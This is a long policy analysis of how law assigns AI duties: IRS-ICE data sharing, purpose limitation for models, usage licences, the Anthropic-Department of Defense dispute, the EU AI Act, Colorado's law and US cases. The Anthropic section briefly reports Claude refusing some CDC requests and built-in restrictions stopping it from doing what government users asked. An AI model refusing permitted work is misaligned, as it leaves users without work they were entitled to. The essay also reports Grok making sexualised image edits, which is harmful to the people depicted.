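Section 6103 of the tax code gives tax records stronger protection, whatever the taxpayer's immigration status. A dispute over that section arose in 2025, when the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to share information with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for criminal investigations. People had given the IRS their addresses to pay tax, and ICE wanted to use those addresses to enforce immigration law.

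Section 6103 permits this kind of secondary use under strict conditions. The requesting agency must supply the taxpayer's name and address. Only officials "personally and directly engaged" in a relevant investigation or proceeding may receive the information, and they may use it solely for that work.

ICE asked the IRS for the latest addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied 47,289, or nearly 4%. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), in about 90% of the successful matches the IRS compared a person's name and taxpayer number with its records but did not check the address that ICE had supplied. The software only required the address field to contain a five- or nine-digit number that could pass as a postcode. Some entries lacked a street name or read "Unknown Address". The IRS later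 estimated that such gaps affected fewer than 5% of the people whose addresses it disclosed, or fewer than about 2,400.

One ICE employee received all the results. The government argued that an officer could be personally and directly engaged in an investigation that began with a broad view of an agency's data. The plaintiffs, who included taxpayer and labour groups, replied that Congress had not allowed the IRS to send records to a data analyst who would then pass them on.

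Federal courts have reached different results depending on what the plaintiffs challenged. In February 2026, the appeals court in Washington, DC, refused to block the agreement itself. It held that Section 6103 probably allows the IRS to disclose addresses when it receives a valid request and rejected the argument that Congress did not mean for agencies to use the provision to request addresses alone on a massive scale.

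On 8 September 2026, however, the same court found that the procedure the IRS had actually used probably broke the law, because it neither required ICE to supply a real address nor limited the results to officials working on the individual cases. The court upheld a November 2025 order barring the IRS from sharing taxpayer information with ICE except in strict compliance with Section 6103. According to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026), the judges also objected that the IRS had automated the review of huge numbers of records without individual checks.

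In February 2026, a federal court in Massachusetts separately barred ICE and its parent department from viewing or using the information they had already received. The government appealed, arguing that the law requires the IRS to share addresses once it receives a valid request, as Thomson Reuters' *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing* reports. On 17 September the appeal was still pending, with a hearing scheduled for 7 October. Both orders are preliminary and apply while the cases continue.

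The orders have provided substantial protection, but they have not established that tax data may be used only for tax purposes. ICE can still obtain addresses through proper requests for particular investigations. The Massachusetts order also came months after the IRS had sent the addresses, and it cannot make officials forget what they had learned.

### People who received no promise

Even so, the taxpayers had a protection that OkCupid's users lacked, because the limits on their data also applied to the recipient. A court could order ICE to stop using the addresses even though ICE had made no promise to the taxpayers. The FTC's settlement with OkCupid placed no such limit on Clarifai.

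Promise-based enforcement can work well for people to whom a company made a clear promise. If a commercial clinic told patients that it would use their recordings only to improve treatment, then sold them to an employer's software supplier, the FTC could bring a deception case. It might also seek deletion of any model trained on the recordings. But the FTC usually has no authority over public or non-profit hospitals, and a vaguer promise would make any case harder to win.

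A job applicant whose voice the employer later analyses is in a weaker position. The clinic promised him nothing, so he can't complain that it broke a promise. He might have a complaint if the employer told him that it was recording the interview only to take notes. If it told him plainly that software would assess his mental health, there would be no deception, and the FTC would have to show that the practice was unfair.

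## Can limits on use be attached to the model itself?

A rule that applied to the model would better protect a job applicant to whom nobody made a promise. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose such a rule, which they call purpose limitation for models. It would limit the hospital's depression detector to medical care no matter who held a copy, even if the model contained no personal data. Some developers already try to do something similar through licences and contracts.

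### One rule for models and one for datasets

The proposal appeared as a preprint in January 2024 and in the *International Journal of Law and Information Technology* in 2025. Its rule for models allows people to train, use and pass on a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Its rule for datasets allows people to train a model on a dataset only if they can prove the purposes for which the data was collected, and the training and later use of the model must follow those purposes.

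The GDPR's purpose limitation rule covers only personal data, so it no longer applies once the hospital has anonymised its recordings. The proposed rules would still apply. A developer would have to define a purpose for the model, such as medical care, that matches what the patients were told.

Suppose the hospital sells its detector to an insurer, which wants to run it on calls from applicants. The proposal would forbid both the sale and the insurer's use of a copy obtained some other way. The insurer also could not hide the detector inside a larger risk formula, because Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to prohibit indirect reuse as well.

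The hospital might instead share the anonymised recordings and medical records, and the insurer might combine them with its own data to train a new model. Buyers of anonymised data currently have little reason to check where it came from, but under the proposal the insurer would have to trace the recordings to their source as soon as it began training. Once it found that patients had given them for psychiatric research, it would have to stop. If it had bought the recordings from a broker and could not trace them, it could not train on them.

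Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call this duty "backward accountability". They argue that without it, nobody could be held responsible after a dataset or model had been transferred several times. The patients cannot trace their data through those transfers, and the applicants do not know that it exists.

Their evidence that insurers obtain such data is the case of UK Biobank. In November 2023, the British newspaper The Observer reported that UK Biobank had given several companies in the insurance sector access to its volunteers' data. UK Biobank defended the projects as health research in the public interest, using data that did not identify anyone. Either way, the data reached companies that many volunteers would not have expected. But this does not show that an insurer used the data to set a price or refuse an applicant.

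UK Biobank's defence also suggests how a company might satisfy the proposed rule for datasets. If volunteers agreed to health research in general, a company that predicts who will fall ill could argue that its work fits the original purpose, even if its customers are insurers.

### Possession as a form of power

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to regulate models before anyone misuses them. They argue that the mere existence of a trained model is a risk, and that the risk is greater when the public has less control over how people might use it. On this view, whoever holds the hospital's detector has a kind of power over almost everyone whose voice has been recorded, including the great majority it will never be used on.

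They give two reasons not to wait until the insurer runs the model, which is when the GDPR would protect the applicant. First, applicants are under pressure to consent. Second, individual violations are hard to prove, often cause little damage and rarely reach a court. An insurer that charged 100,000 people slightly too much might never be sued.

The second reason fits the enforcement record in Europe, where regulators acted in time mainly when somebody told them about a plan. But having the model gives some people much more power than others. A student who downloads Kintsugi's model can score a friend's voice but cannot raise the friend's premium. An insurer already has the recordings and decides on applications, so it can do much more with the model. The argument is therefore stronger for controlling organisations that make decisions about people than for controlling everyone who has a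 copy.

Under the proposal, developers would register with a supervisory authority if others could reuse their model in a high-risk way, even if its main purpose was harmless. This would let regulators learn about models early. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier suggest starting from the database of high-risk systems that the EU's AI Act requires. In a June 2025 talk, they described a tiered system for registering and monitoring models and restricting their purposes.

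Registration would bring the hospital's detector to a regulator's attention before release, while the hospital could still change the terms. Organisations that reuse models would have to register too, because a register of developers alone would not show that an insurer had downloaded a published copy. The regulator would also have to decide which models are open to high-risk reuse. Nearly all language models might qualify, since they can infer personal attributes from ordinary text.

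### Models without a single purpose

The developer of a large language model cannot describe its purpose in one sentence, as a hospital can for a depression detector. In comments to Britain's data protection regulator, the Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, described training in two steps. A developer first trains a "core model", which is adapted with further data only after an organisation has specified a use. At the first step, the model may have no specific purpose that a regulator could limit it to.

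Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier see the reuse of a few models for ever more purposes as part of the danger, and they criticise the AI Act's exemptions for open-source and generative AI. This explains why they do not want to exempt general-purpose models, but it leaves open how to define those models' purpose. If a regulator accepted "general-purpose AI" as a purpose, the rule would permit almost any use, but rejecting it would effectively ban the models.

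The strict version could also prevent uses that the two would welcome. Kintsugi's detector was built on Whisper, which OpenAI trained on speech from people who were not providing it for research on depression. Kintsugi would therefore probably have broken the rule even if it had served only clinics.

A regulator could instead apply the limit when a developer adapts a general model with specialised data. The hospital collected its recordings from particular patients for a stated purpose, and the adapted model could be limited to that purpose. This would make the rule workable for the detector. The objection still applies to general-purpose models, though, because an insurer could avoid the rule by giving an ordinary language model a transcript of an applicant's call and asking about signs of low mood.

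### Broad purposes and harmful ones

Organisations might also write purposes so broadly that the rule has little effect. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier recognise this problem in the GDPR, complaining that organisations apply the compatibility test to themselves, using criteria that are "somewhat insubstantial and arbitrary". In the preprint, their own rule for datasets requires training to follow the original purpose, but their project page only requires the model's purpose to be compatible with it. The looser wording would bring back many of the arguments they want to avoid.

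Medical researchers often ask for broad consent, which covers several possible projects, because they can't predict what they will want to study. Supporters justify this by the public benefits of medical research. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that this justification does not extend to reuse for private interests. That is a good reason to reject a consent form for "health research and related services" if insurance pricing counts as a related service. However, the rule would depend on a regulator with the power to refuse a purpose as too vague and enough staff to read the forms.

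Another problem would remain even if every purpose were precise. Suppose an insurer pays 10,000 people for recordings, tells them plainly that it will use the recordings to build a model for setting premiums, and then uses the model only for that. The data and the model have the same purpose, so the insurer has complied with both rules, but an applicant is no better off than if the insurer had bought the hospital's model.

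The proposal can stop an organisation from using a model built for care against applicants, but not from building a new one for that purpose. To protect applicants from both, a legislator would also have to restrict the use itself, for instance by forbidding insurers to estimate mental illness from a voice.

### Published copies and lost benefits

The hospital cannot recall a published model, but the proposed rule would bind anyone who uses a copy as well as whoever released it. An insurer in the EU that ran the model on applicants would break the law no matter where it got the file. The regulator would still have to find out how the insurer was using the model internally, and it would have little influence over insurers outside the EU.

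The greater difficulty is that the proposal's ban on transfers for purposes other than medical care might make open release unlawful, because a developer that lets anyone download a model cannot ensure that every recipient will use it for medical care. Under a strict reading, Kintsugi would have had to check who wanted its model and how they planned to use it. These checks would keep out some insurers, but also some researchers who could not or would not complete the paperwork.

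Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that purpose limitation would help research overall. Patients volunteer because they trust that their data will serve the common good, and they may stop if hospitals let companies use it for something else. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would therefore change the GDPR's special treatment of research so that models and anonymised datasets derived from research data could be used only for research.

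They may be right about trust, but some useful work would still be lost. If the hospital's recordings turned out to contain early signs of Parkinson's disease, the hospital could ask each patient to agree to the new study, provided the data were identifiable. With properly anonymised data, it could not tell which recording belonged to a patient who refused. A strict rule could therefore permanently limit anonymised recordings to their original purpose. Lawmakers could reduce this loss by letting an independent body approve new purposes that serve the public, though companies could then argue over what each exception covers.

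### Licences that forbid certain uses

A developer can use a licence to restrict what people do with its model, without waiting for a new law. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) let people download and adapt a model but forbid specific uses. Anyone who passes on the model or an adapted version must impose the same restrictions on the next user. BLOOM, a language model built by a large research collaboration, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were both released under such licences in 2022.

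By the end of 2023, developers had attached RAIL licences to about 40,000 software and model repositories. Many of these were presumably adaptations of a few popular models, whose licences required adapters to keep the same terms. The figure is evidence that developers will accept such terms, but not that users obey them. There is also little public evidence of anyone enforcing them.

Stable Diffusion's licence forbids uses that discriminate against people because of their predicted personal characteristics. Similar wording in the detector's licence would cover an employer who rejects applicants with high depression scores. But Stable Diffusion's licence also forbids using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results. Copying all of its restrictions would rule out the detector's main use, so the hospital would need to write its own list.

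The hospital would then have to find out who was breaking the terms. An insurer that runs a downloaded model on its own computers sends nothing back to the hospital. Even if the hospital learned of the misuse, it would have to decide whether to spend money on a lawsuit to benefit applicants it had never met. The applicants could not normally sue under the licence themselves, because they were not parties to it.

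Kintsugi's Apache 2.0 licence lists no forbidden uses, so the company's description of intended uses is only advice. If Kintsugi had chosen a stricter licence, the company's closure might have left nobody to enforce it.

### Usage policies

Developers that run a model on their own servers can monitor accounts, so they are better able to enforce a usage policy, the rules on what customers may not do with the model. Anthropic, for example, requires users of its Claude models to avoid "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". For the ordinary commercial version, the company also trains Claude to behave in certain ways and uses software that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene.

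Anthropic has much less control over Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its monitoring software records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores or directly observe how the military uses the model. The court described the usage policy for this work as "a purely contractual limit".

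Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense is therefore a good test of what a contract can do when the deployer is powerful and the developer can't see what the deployer is doing.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025, the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy that applied to the department permitted work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

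That autumn, while discussing a new platform, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

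The department held that a supplier should not decide how the military uses its tools. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a government that misuses its armed forces but not the head of an AI company. An officer planning a lawful operation also has good reason to want to know beforehand that the software will work.

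The two sides disagreed about how much control Anthropic had sought. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, said the company had wanted the department to ask for permission in real time whenever it needed an exception to a prohibition. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The California judge found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to it.

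Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving those that needed time to switch up to six months. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

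Anthropic challenged these actions in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled largely in its favour. The judge found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and gone beyond what the law on supply chain risks allows. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. But according to evidence the government did not rebut, the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has it.

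Even so, the judge accepted that the department was "free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The ruling protected Anthropic from retaliation but did not require the department to accept its terms.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a 2018 law. The majority held that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to prevent it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). It noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It also held that the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential, and not because Anthropic supported more regulation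 of AI.

The two courts applied different laws and also considered different risks. The California judge gave weight to the fact that Anthropic could not interfere with a model after delivery. The majority in Washington worried about what Anthropic might build into a model before delivery. On that view, a trained refusal that works can itself be a reason to exclude the supplier. The California ruling describes a case in which the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the judge found no sign that anyone there thought the refusals were malicious.

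On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considered a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided on the request when Morse wrote on 20 November.

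Without waiting for the outcome, the department was preparing in September to move all its classified AI work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By early October, it had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). It had previously used Claude to analyse intelligence through a system called Maven.

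Anthropic kept its limits on Claude but lost any influence over what the department does with AI. Whether the two uses it wanted to prevent go ahead now depends on the law and on the terms other suppliers have accepted. Its refusal may still have had some value, because it made the department's demand public and led two courts to examine it.

An insurer could not retaliate as the government did, and a developer could sue it for breach of contract, as it could any other customer. But an insurer could change suppliers, and Kintsugi's model is already available without restrictions. A legal rule such as the one Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose would deal with this better than a contract, because every supplier and insurer would have to follow it. The rule would be less dependable against a government, which could write itself an exemption.

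## How do current laws divide duties between developers and deployers?

The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. For most other systems, a developer's duties depend largely on the purpose the developer has stated for the system. The United States has no equivalent national law, so duties there come from state laws, lawsuits and the cases the Federal Trade Commission chooses to bring.

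### What the AI Act asks of each side

The Act bans some practices outright and applies most of its other duties only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, as many medical devices do, or if it helps keep such a product safe. It is also high-risk if its developer intends it for a purpose listed in Annex III. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing as examples, although the insurance entry covers only life and health insurance.

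In the amended text compiled in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the definition of intended purpose covers a developer's sales material as well as its instructions. A developer therefore can't write "for clinics only" in the manual and advertise to insurers. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is likewise not enough if the developer otherwise presents its system as suitable for almost anything, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

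Before releasing a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, the developer must identify and reduce its risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must also keep track of where the training data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected, although the Act does not require the model's purpose to match that original purpose. The developer must give deployers instructions that explain what the system is for, how accurate it is and how to oversee it.

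The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' duties. They must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Deployers that control the input data must make sure it suits the system's intended purpose. Deployers must also tell people when an Annex III system helps make decisions about them. If they have reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, they must stop using it and alert the developer and the authorities.

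Some deployers must also assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* quotes the rule, which covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, what harm it could do and how they would respond. Of the Act's duties, this one deals most directly with affected persons, but it does not apply to most private employers.

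### Which duties apply in December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from August 2026.

| Rule | Who must comply | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as inferring emotions at work | Developers and deployers | Since 2 February 2025 |
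| Documentation for general-purpose models | Developers of those models | Since 2 August 2025, or from 2 August 2027 for models released before then |
| Telling people that a system is reading their emotions | Deployers | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Developers and deployers | Since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III purposes | Developers and deployers | From 2 December 2027 |
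| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Developers and deployers | From 2 August 2028 |

The Act mostly exempts high-risk systems that are already in use by the last two dates. An insurer that starts using a pricing system in November 2027 would owe none of the high-risk duties until someone significantly changed the system's design. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

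This spares companies the cost of reassessing products they built under older rules. But it also rewards an insurer for launching a system before the deadline and leaving it unchanged, even if a redesign would make it more accurate.

### The hospital

The Act does not apply to the hospital's researchers while they develop and test their depression detector, because it excludes research and development before release. If the hospital then uses the detector to screen its own patients, it becomes both developer and deployer. Software that helps diagnose patients usually counts as a medical device, so the high-risk duties would probably apply from August 2028.

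The hospital may have far fewer duties if it only publishes the model. The European Commission explains that a model becomes an AI system only with further components, such as a user interface. The Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose models, but a depression detector can do only one job, so a bare file that turns audio into two scores seems to fall outside both sets of rules. Kintsugi released its model with thresholds and tools for users, and a regulator might call that package a system. That classification would depend more on the packaging than on what an insurer could do with the model.

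The hospital can publish the model without assessing the risk to applicants, which is a significant gap in a law that relies on developers to foresee misuse.

### The employer

An employer in the EU that runs the model on recorded job interviews is probably breaking the law already. Article 5 bans systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. CMS notes that the ban covers recruitment under the Commission's guidelines. An employer might claim the medical exception because depression is an illness, but Lewis Silkin (2025) reports that the exception is narrow under the guidelines and that systems that detect burnout or depression at work remain banned. The guidelines do not bind courts, but a regulator is likely to follow them.

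The ban protects applicants regardless of how the hospital obtained its data, what its licence permits or how accurate the model is. It also applies to a model that an employer builds from scratch with recordings from fully informed volunteers, although purpose limitation for models would allow such a model.

But the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or face. CMS lists emotion inference from written text among the practices that remain legal. An employer could therefore transcribe the interview and ask a language model to look for signs of low mood. This would still be a high-risk use because it helps decide whom to hire, but the employer's duties for such uses would not apply until December 2027. A private employer would then have to tell applicants about the system and oversee it, but would usually not have to assess its effect on their fundamental rights.

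### The insurer

The ban on inferring emotions does not protect people who phone an insurer. CMS gives the example of a call centre, which may use voice recognition to track its customers' emotions but not its employees'. Since August 2026, the insurer has had to tell callers about the voice model if it counts as emotion recognition.

A ban on social scoring, in force since February 2025, comes closer to the theory of contextual integrity. It forbids scoring people on their behaviour or personal characteristics when the score leads to bad treatment in a social context unrelated to the one their data came from. The ban might stop an insurer from buying months of recordings from a therapy app and using them to rank applicants. It would probably not stop the insurer from scoring an applicant on a single call, because the ban concerns scoring over a period of time and the recording already comes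 from an insurance context.

From December 2027, the model will count as a high-risk system when a life or health insurer uses it to set prices. This classification depends on the system's purpose, so it still applies if the insurer feeds the voice signal into a larger formula that never displays a depression score. Arthur Cox reports that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, so the classification also applies if an underwriter approves each price.

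The insurer would usually take on the developer's duties as well. If it downloads the bare model and builds pricing software around it, it is the developer of that software. If it buys a finished product that was not high-risk and uses it for pricing, it becomes the developer under the European Commission's *Article 25*, because it has given the product a new high-risk purpose. In both cases, the system must be tested for use on insurance applicants, and the insurer is best placed to do that.

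The wording is less clear if the insurer buys the hospital's finished clinical tool. That part of Article 25 applies only to systems that are not already high-risk, and the clinical tool is probably high-risk as a medical device. Another part covers anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. The definition of that term includes modifying the system's intended purpose, but it also requires a change to the system, and the insurer might run the same software. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) treats a change of intended purpose as a kind of substantial modification, which is the more sensible reading. On the narrower reading, the insurer would break its duty to follow the instructions, but nobody would have to test the tool on applicants.

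When an insurer takes over as developer, the original developer must help it. Under the 2026 amendment, this includes sharing technical documentation, explaining known limitations and giving access for testing, and a developer that fails to do so can be fined. The duty does not apply if the original developer clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. This exception protects a hospital from having to help an insurer it did not want as a customer. It may also protect applicants, because the insurer will find it harder to meet its own duties without the hospital's documents.

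An insurer that meets all of these duties could still charge people more because they sound depressed. The Act would require the insurer to test and oversee the model, assess its effect on applicants' rights and tell them about it, but does not forbid the practice. An applicant who objects to the higher price itself would have to rely on the GDPR's rules on health data, or on insurance and discrimination law.

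### General-purpose models

The developer of a large language model cannot test it for every use, so Article 53 of the EU AI Act instead requires the developer to document the model's capabilities and limitations for companies that build systems on it. The company that turns the model into a hiring or insurance product must then meet the high-risk duties for that product. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes four groups: those who make the model, those who fine-tune it, those who integrate it into a product and those who deploy the product.

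This arrangement works well for an insurer that builds pricing software on a commercial language model, because the insurer will receive the documents and know what it plans to do with the model. An insurer whose staff use a general chatbot to price policies would become the developer of a high-risk system under Article 25, though its managers might not realise it. Article 53 does not give a right to the documents to applicants or to a company that only deploys someone else's product.

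Little of this may reach a specialised product such as Kintsugi's model, which was built on Whisper. Whisper mainly transcribes speech and probably isn't general enough for Article 53 to apply. Because Kintsugi has closed, an insurer that used the model would have to rely on the published model card and its own tests.

### The ban on intimate deepfakes

The 2026 amendment goes further than the rest of the Act in making developers responsible for uses they did not intend. It bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent.

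A developer breaks the ban if it releases a system for this purpose, or if the system lacks adequate safeguards and can produce such material as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. The amendment's preamble suggests cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, but also filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. Safeguards built in during training may therefore not be enough, because the developer must also correct misuse that people report after release.

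A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system to make the prohibited material. An advertising agency that uses an image generator with weak safeguards to make ordinary advertisements does not break the ban, even if the generator's developer does.

This division suits the Grok case, in which X and xAI blamed their users. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who uses AI to undress a neighbour in a photo for amusement is not a deployer, though national criminal law may apply. Responsibility under the Act therefore falls mainly on the developer. The European Commission's AI Office now supervises AI systems built into very large platforms such as X.

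However, many of Grok's images would have been legal under this ban, because it does not cover partly nude pictures of adults that do not reveal intimate parts. Legislators had reason to set this limit, since a broader ban could have applied to virtual fitting rooms for swimwear. Women whose photographs Grok edited to show them in bikinis would need to rely on other laws.

### Colorado's narrower law

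Colorado passed the first comprehensive American state law on AI in 2024, but it never took effect. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. xAI challenged the law, and *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May, about six weeks before the original was due to take effect.

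The new law, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, including those on jobs. It drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and replaces it with notices, explanations after an unfavourable decision, a right to correct information and meaningful human review (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026).

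These rights could help a job applicant in Denver, who would at least learn that software had influenced his rejection. The right to correction may help less with a depression score, because the recording of his voice is accurate and he wants to correct what the software inferred from it. Colorado has also dropped broad impact assessments, which makes employers less likely to consider the harm before they reject anyone.

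Developers will have to document the kinds of data they trained on and their systems' limitations. Mondaq reports that liability depends on the intended use and that the law voids any contract term making one party pay for another's violations. A developer that sells a detector for clinics should therefore be less likely to be liable if an employer misuses it. A developer that sells one for hiring can't make its customers pay for its own violations. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so a job applicant can't sue the developer or the employer under it.

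### Mobley v. Workday

American discrimination law already lets job applicants sue employers, and a case in California will test whether they can also sue the company that supplies the screening software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through the screening platform of Workday, a business software company. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that every application was rejected, often within minutes and before anyone at the employer had opened his file. In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers.

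In July 2024, a California federal court rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing suggested that Workday recruited candidates for employers. But the court let him argue that Workday was the employers' agent. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that the employers had allegedly handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates. Mobley received one rejection late at night, less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no human had made the decision. The court was also concerned that companies could escape liability by delegating hiring decisions to software.

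The case was still pending in April 2026, and the court had not decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* (2026) reported that month that the court had provisionally allowed other applicants to join Mobley's age discrimination claim. One product can screen applicants for many employers, so a successful claim against its developer could cover far more people than a lawsuit against any one employer.

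The ruling gives developers a reason to check how their software affects applicants, at least if they run it for employers and it rejects people. The ruling would be much harder to apply to the hospital, because an employer that downloads a free model, runs it on its own computers and chooses its own threshold has not delegated anything to it. A developer that stays involved, and so could monitor its customers and correct mistakes, may therefore face more legal risk than one that publishes a model and has no further involvement.

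### The Rytr reversal

The FTC has moved away from holding developers responsible for what customers might do. In September 2024, it took action against Rytr, which sold AI writing tools, including one that drafted customer reviews. The agency alleged that offering the review tool was unfair and gave others the means to deceive people. Its final order, in December 2024, banned Rytr from offering any AI service dedicated to reviews or testimonials. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, voted against both the complaint and the settlement, according to Mondaq.

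On 22 December 2025, the FTC set the order aside. Inside Privacy reports that the agency no longer considered the alleged facts a violation of Section 5 and found that the order had burdened AI innovation without benefiting consumers. A review generator can help a customer write an honest review or help a seller invent a fake one. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* concludes that the agency will want evidence of harm before it calls a product with both kinds of use unfair.

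Narayanan and Kapoor's point about phishing emails supports this decision, since the text of a review does not show whether the writer bought the product. But Rytr could have noticed an account that generated thousands of reviews, and a narrower order might have required it to look for such accounts. The FTC withdrew the whole order, which left Rytr with no duty under it to look for them.

Because of the reversal, the FTC is unlikely to object to a model from a developer like Kintsugi merely because an employer could misuse it. The agency says in its announcement, quoted by Wiggin and Dana, that it will still pursue those who use AI to break the law, so the employer could still be a target. European law on intimate deepfakes takes nearly the opposite approach. A developer can break it by releasing a tool with many lawful uses if one harmful use is foreseeable and the safeguards are poor.

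### What each side doesn't know about the other

These laws work best when deployers understand the model and developers know how people use it. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argued in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023) that it is often unrealistic to expect this knowledge. Many companies may contribute to one system, and each can see only part of the supply chain, a limit the paper calls the "accountability horizon".

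The AI Act's categories can also be too simple. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) finds that real supply chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's predefined roles. For example, an insurer's contractor might add the third-party copy of Kintsugi's model to a pricing formula. The insurer's staff might not know that the formula includes a depression detector, let alone whose voices it was trained on.

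A consultant who helps organisations prepare for the Act wrote for IAPP that many of them read the rules for developers and conclude that compliance is "the vendor's job". The consultant also repeatedly found that deployers lacked evidence of how they used and monitored their systems. Rite Aid fits this description because it had no working procedure to count false matches. The consultant was describing experience with their own clients, which does not show how common these problems are.

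Developers, by contrast, often cannot see how their models are used. Anthropic could not directly observe how the US military used Claude, and a developer that publishes a model may not even know who has a copy. Customers also keep commercial secrets. An insurer, for example, has little reason to tell a supplier how it sets prices. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor customers closely, but it may then see medical or personal information that those customers have promised to protect.

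The amended Act requires deployers to report serious incidents to the developer, and requires suppliers of components for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and help they will provide. The second duty does not apply to free, open-source components unless they are general-purpose models. A hospital would have to negotiate such an agreement if it sold its detector to a company building insurance software, but not if it gave the detector away under an open licence.

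## Where should the duties sit?

Legislators can place the duty to prevent harm on the organisation that uses a model, on the developer that built it, or on both. They can also ban particular uses, whoever built the system. All four approaches have serious supporters, who disagree partly because they worry about different harms.

### Regulating use and harm

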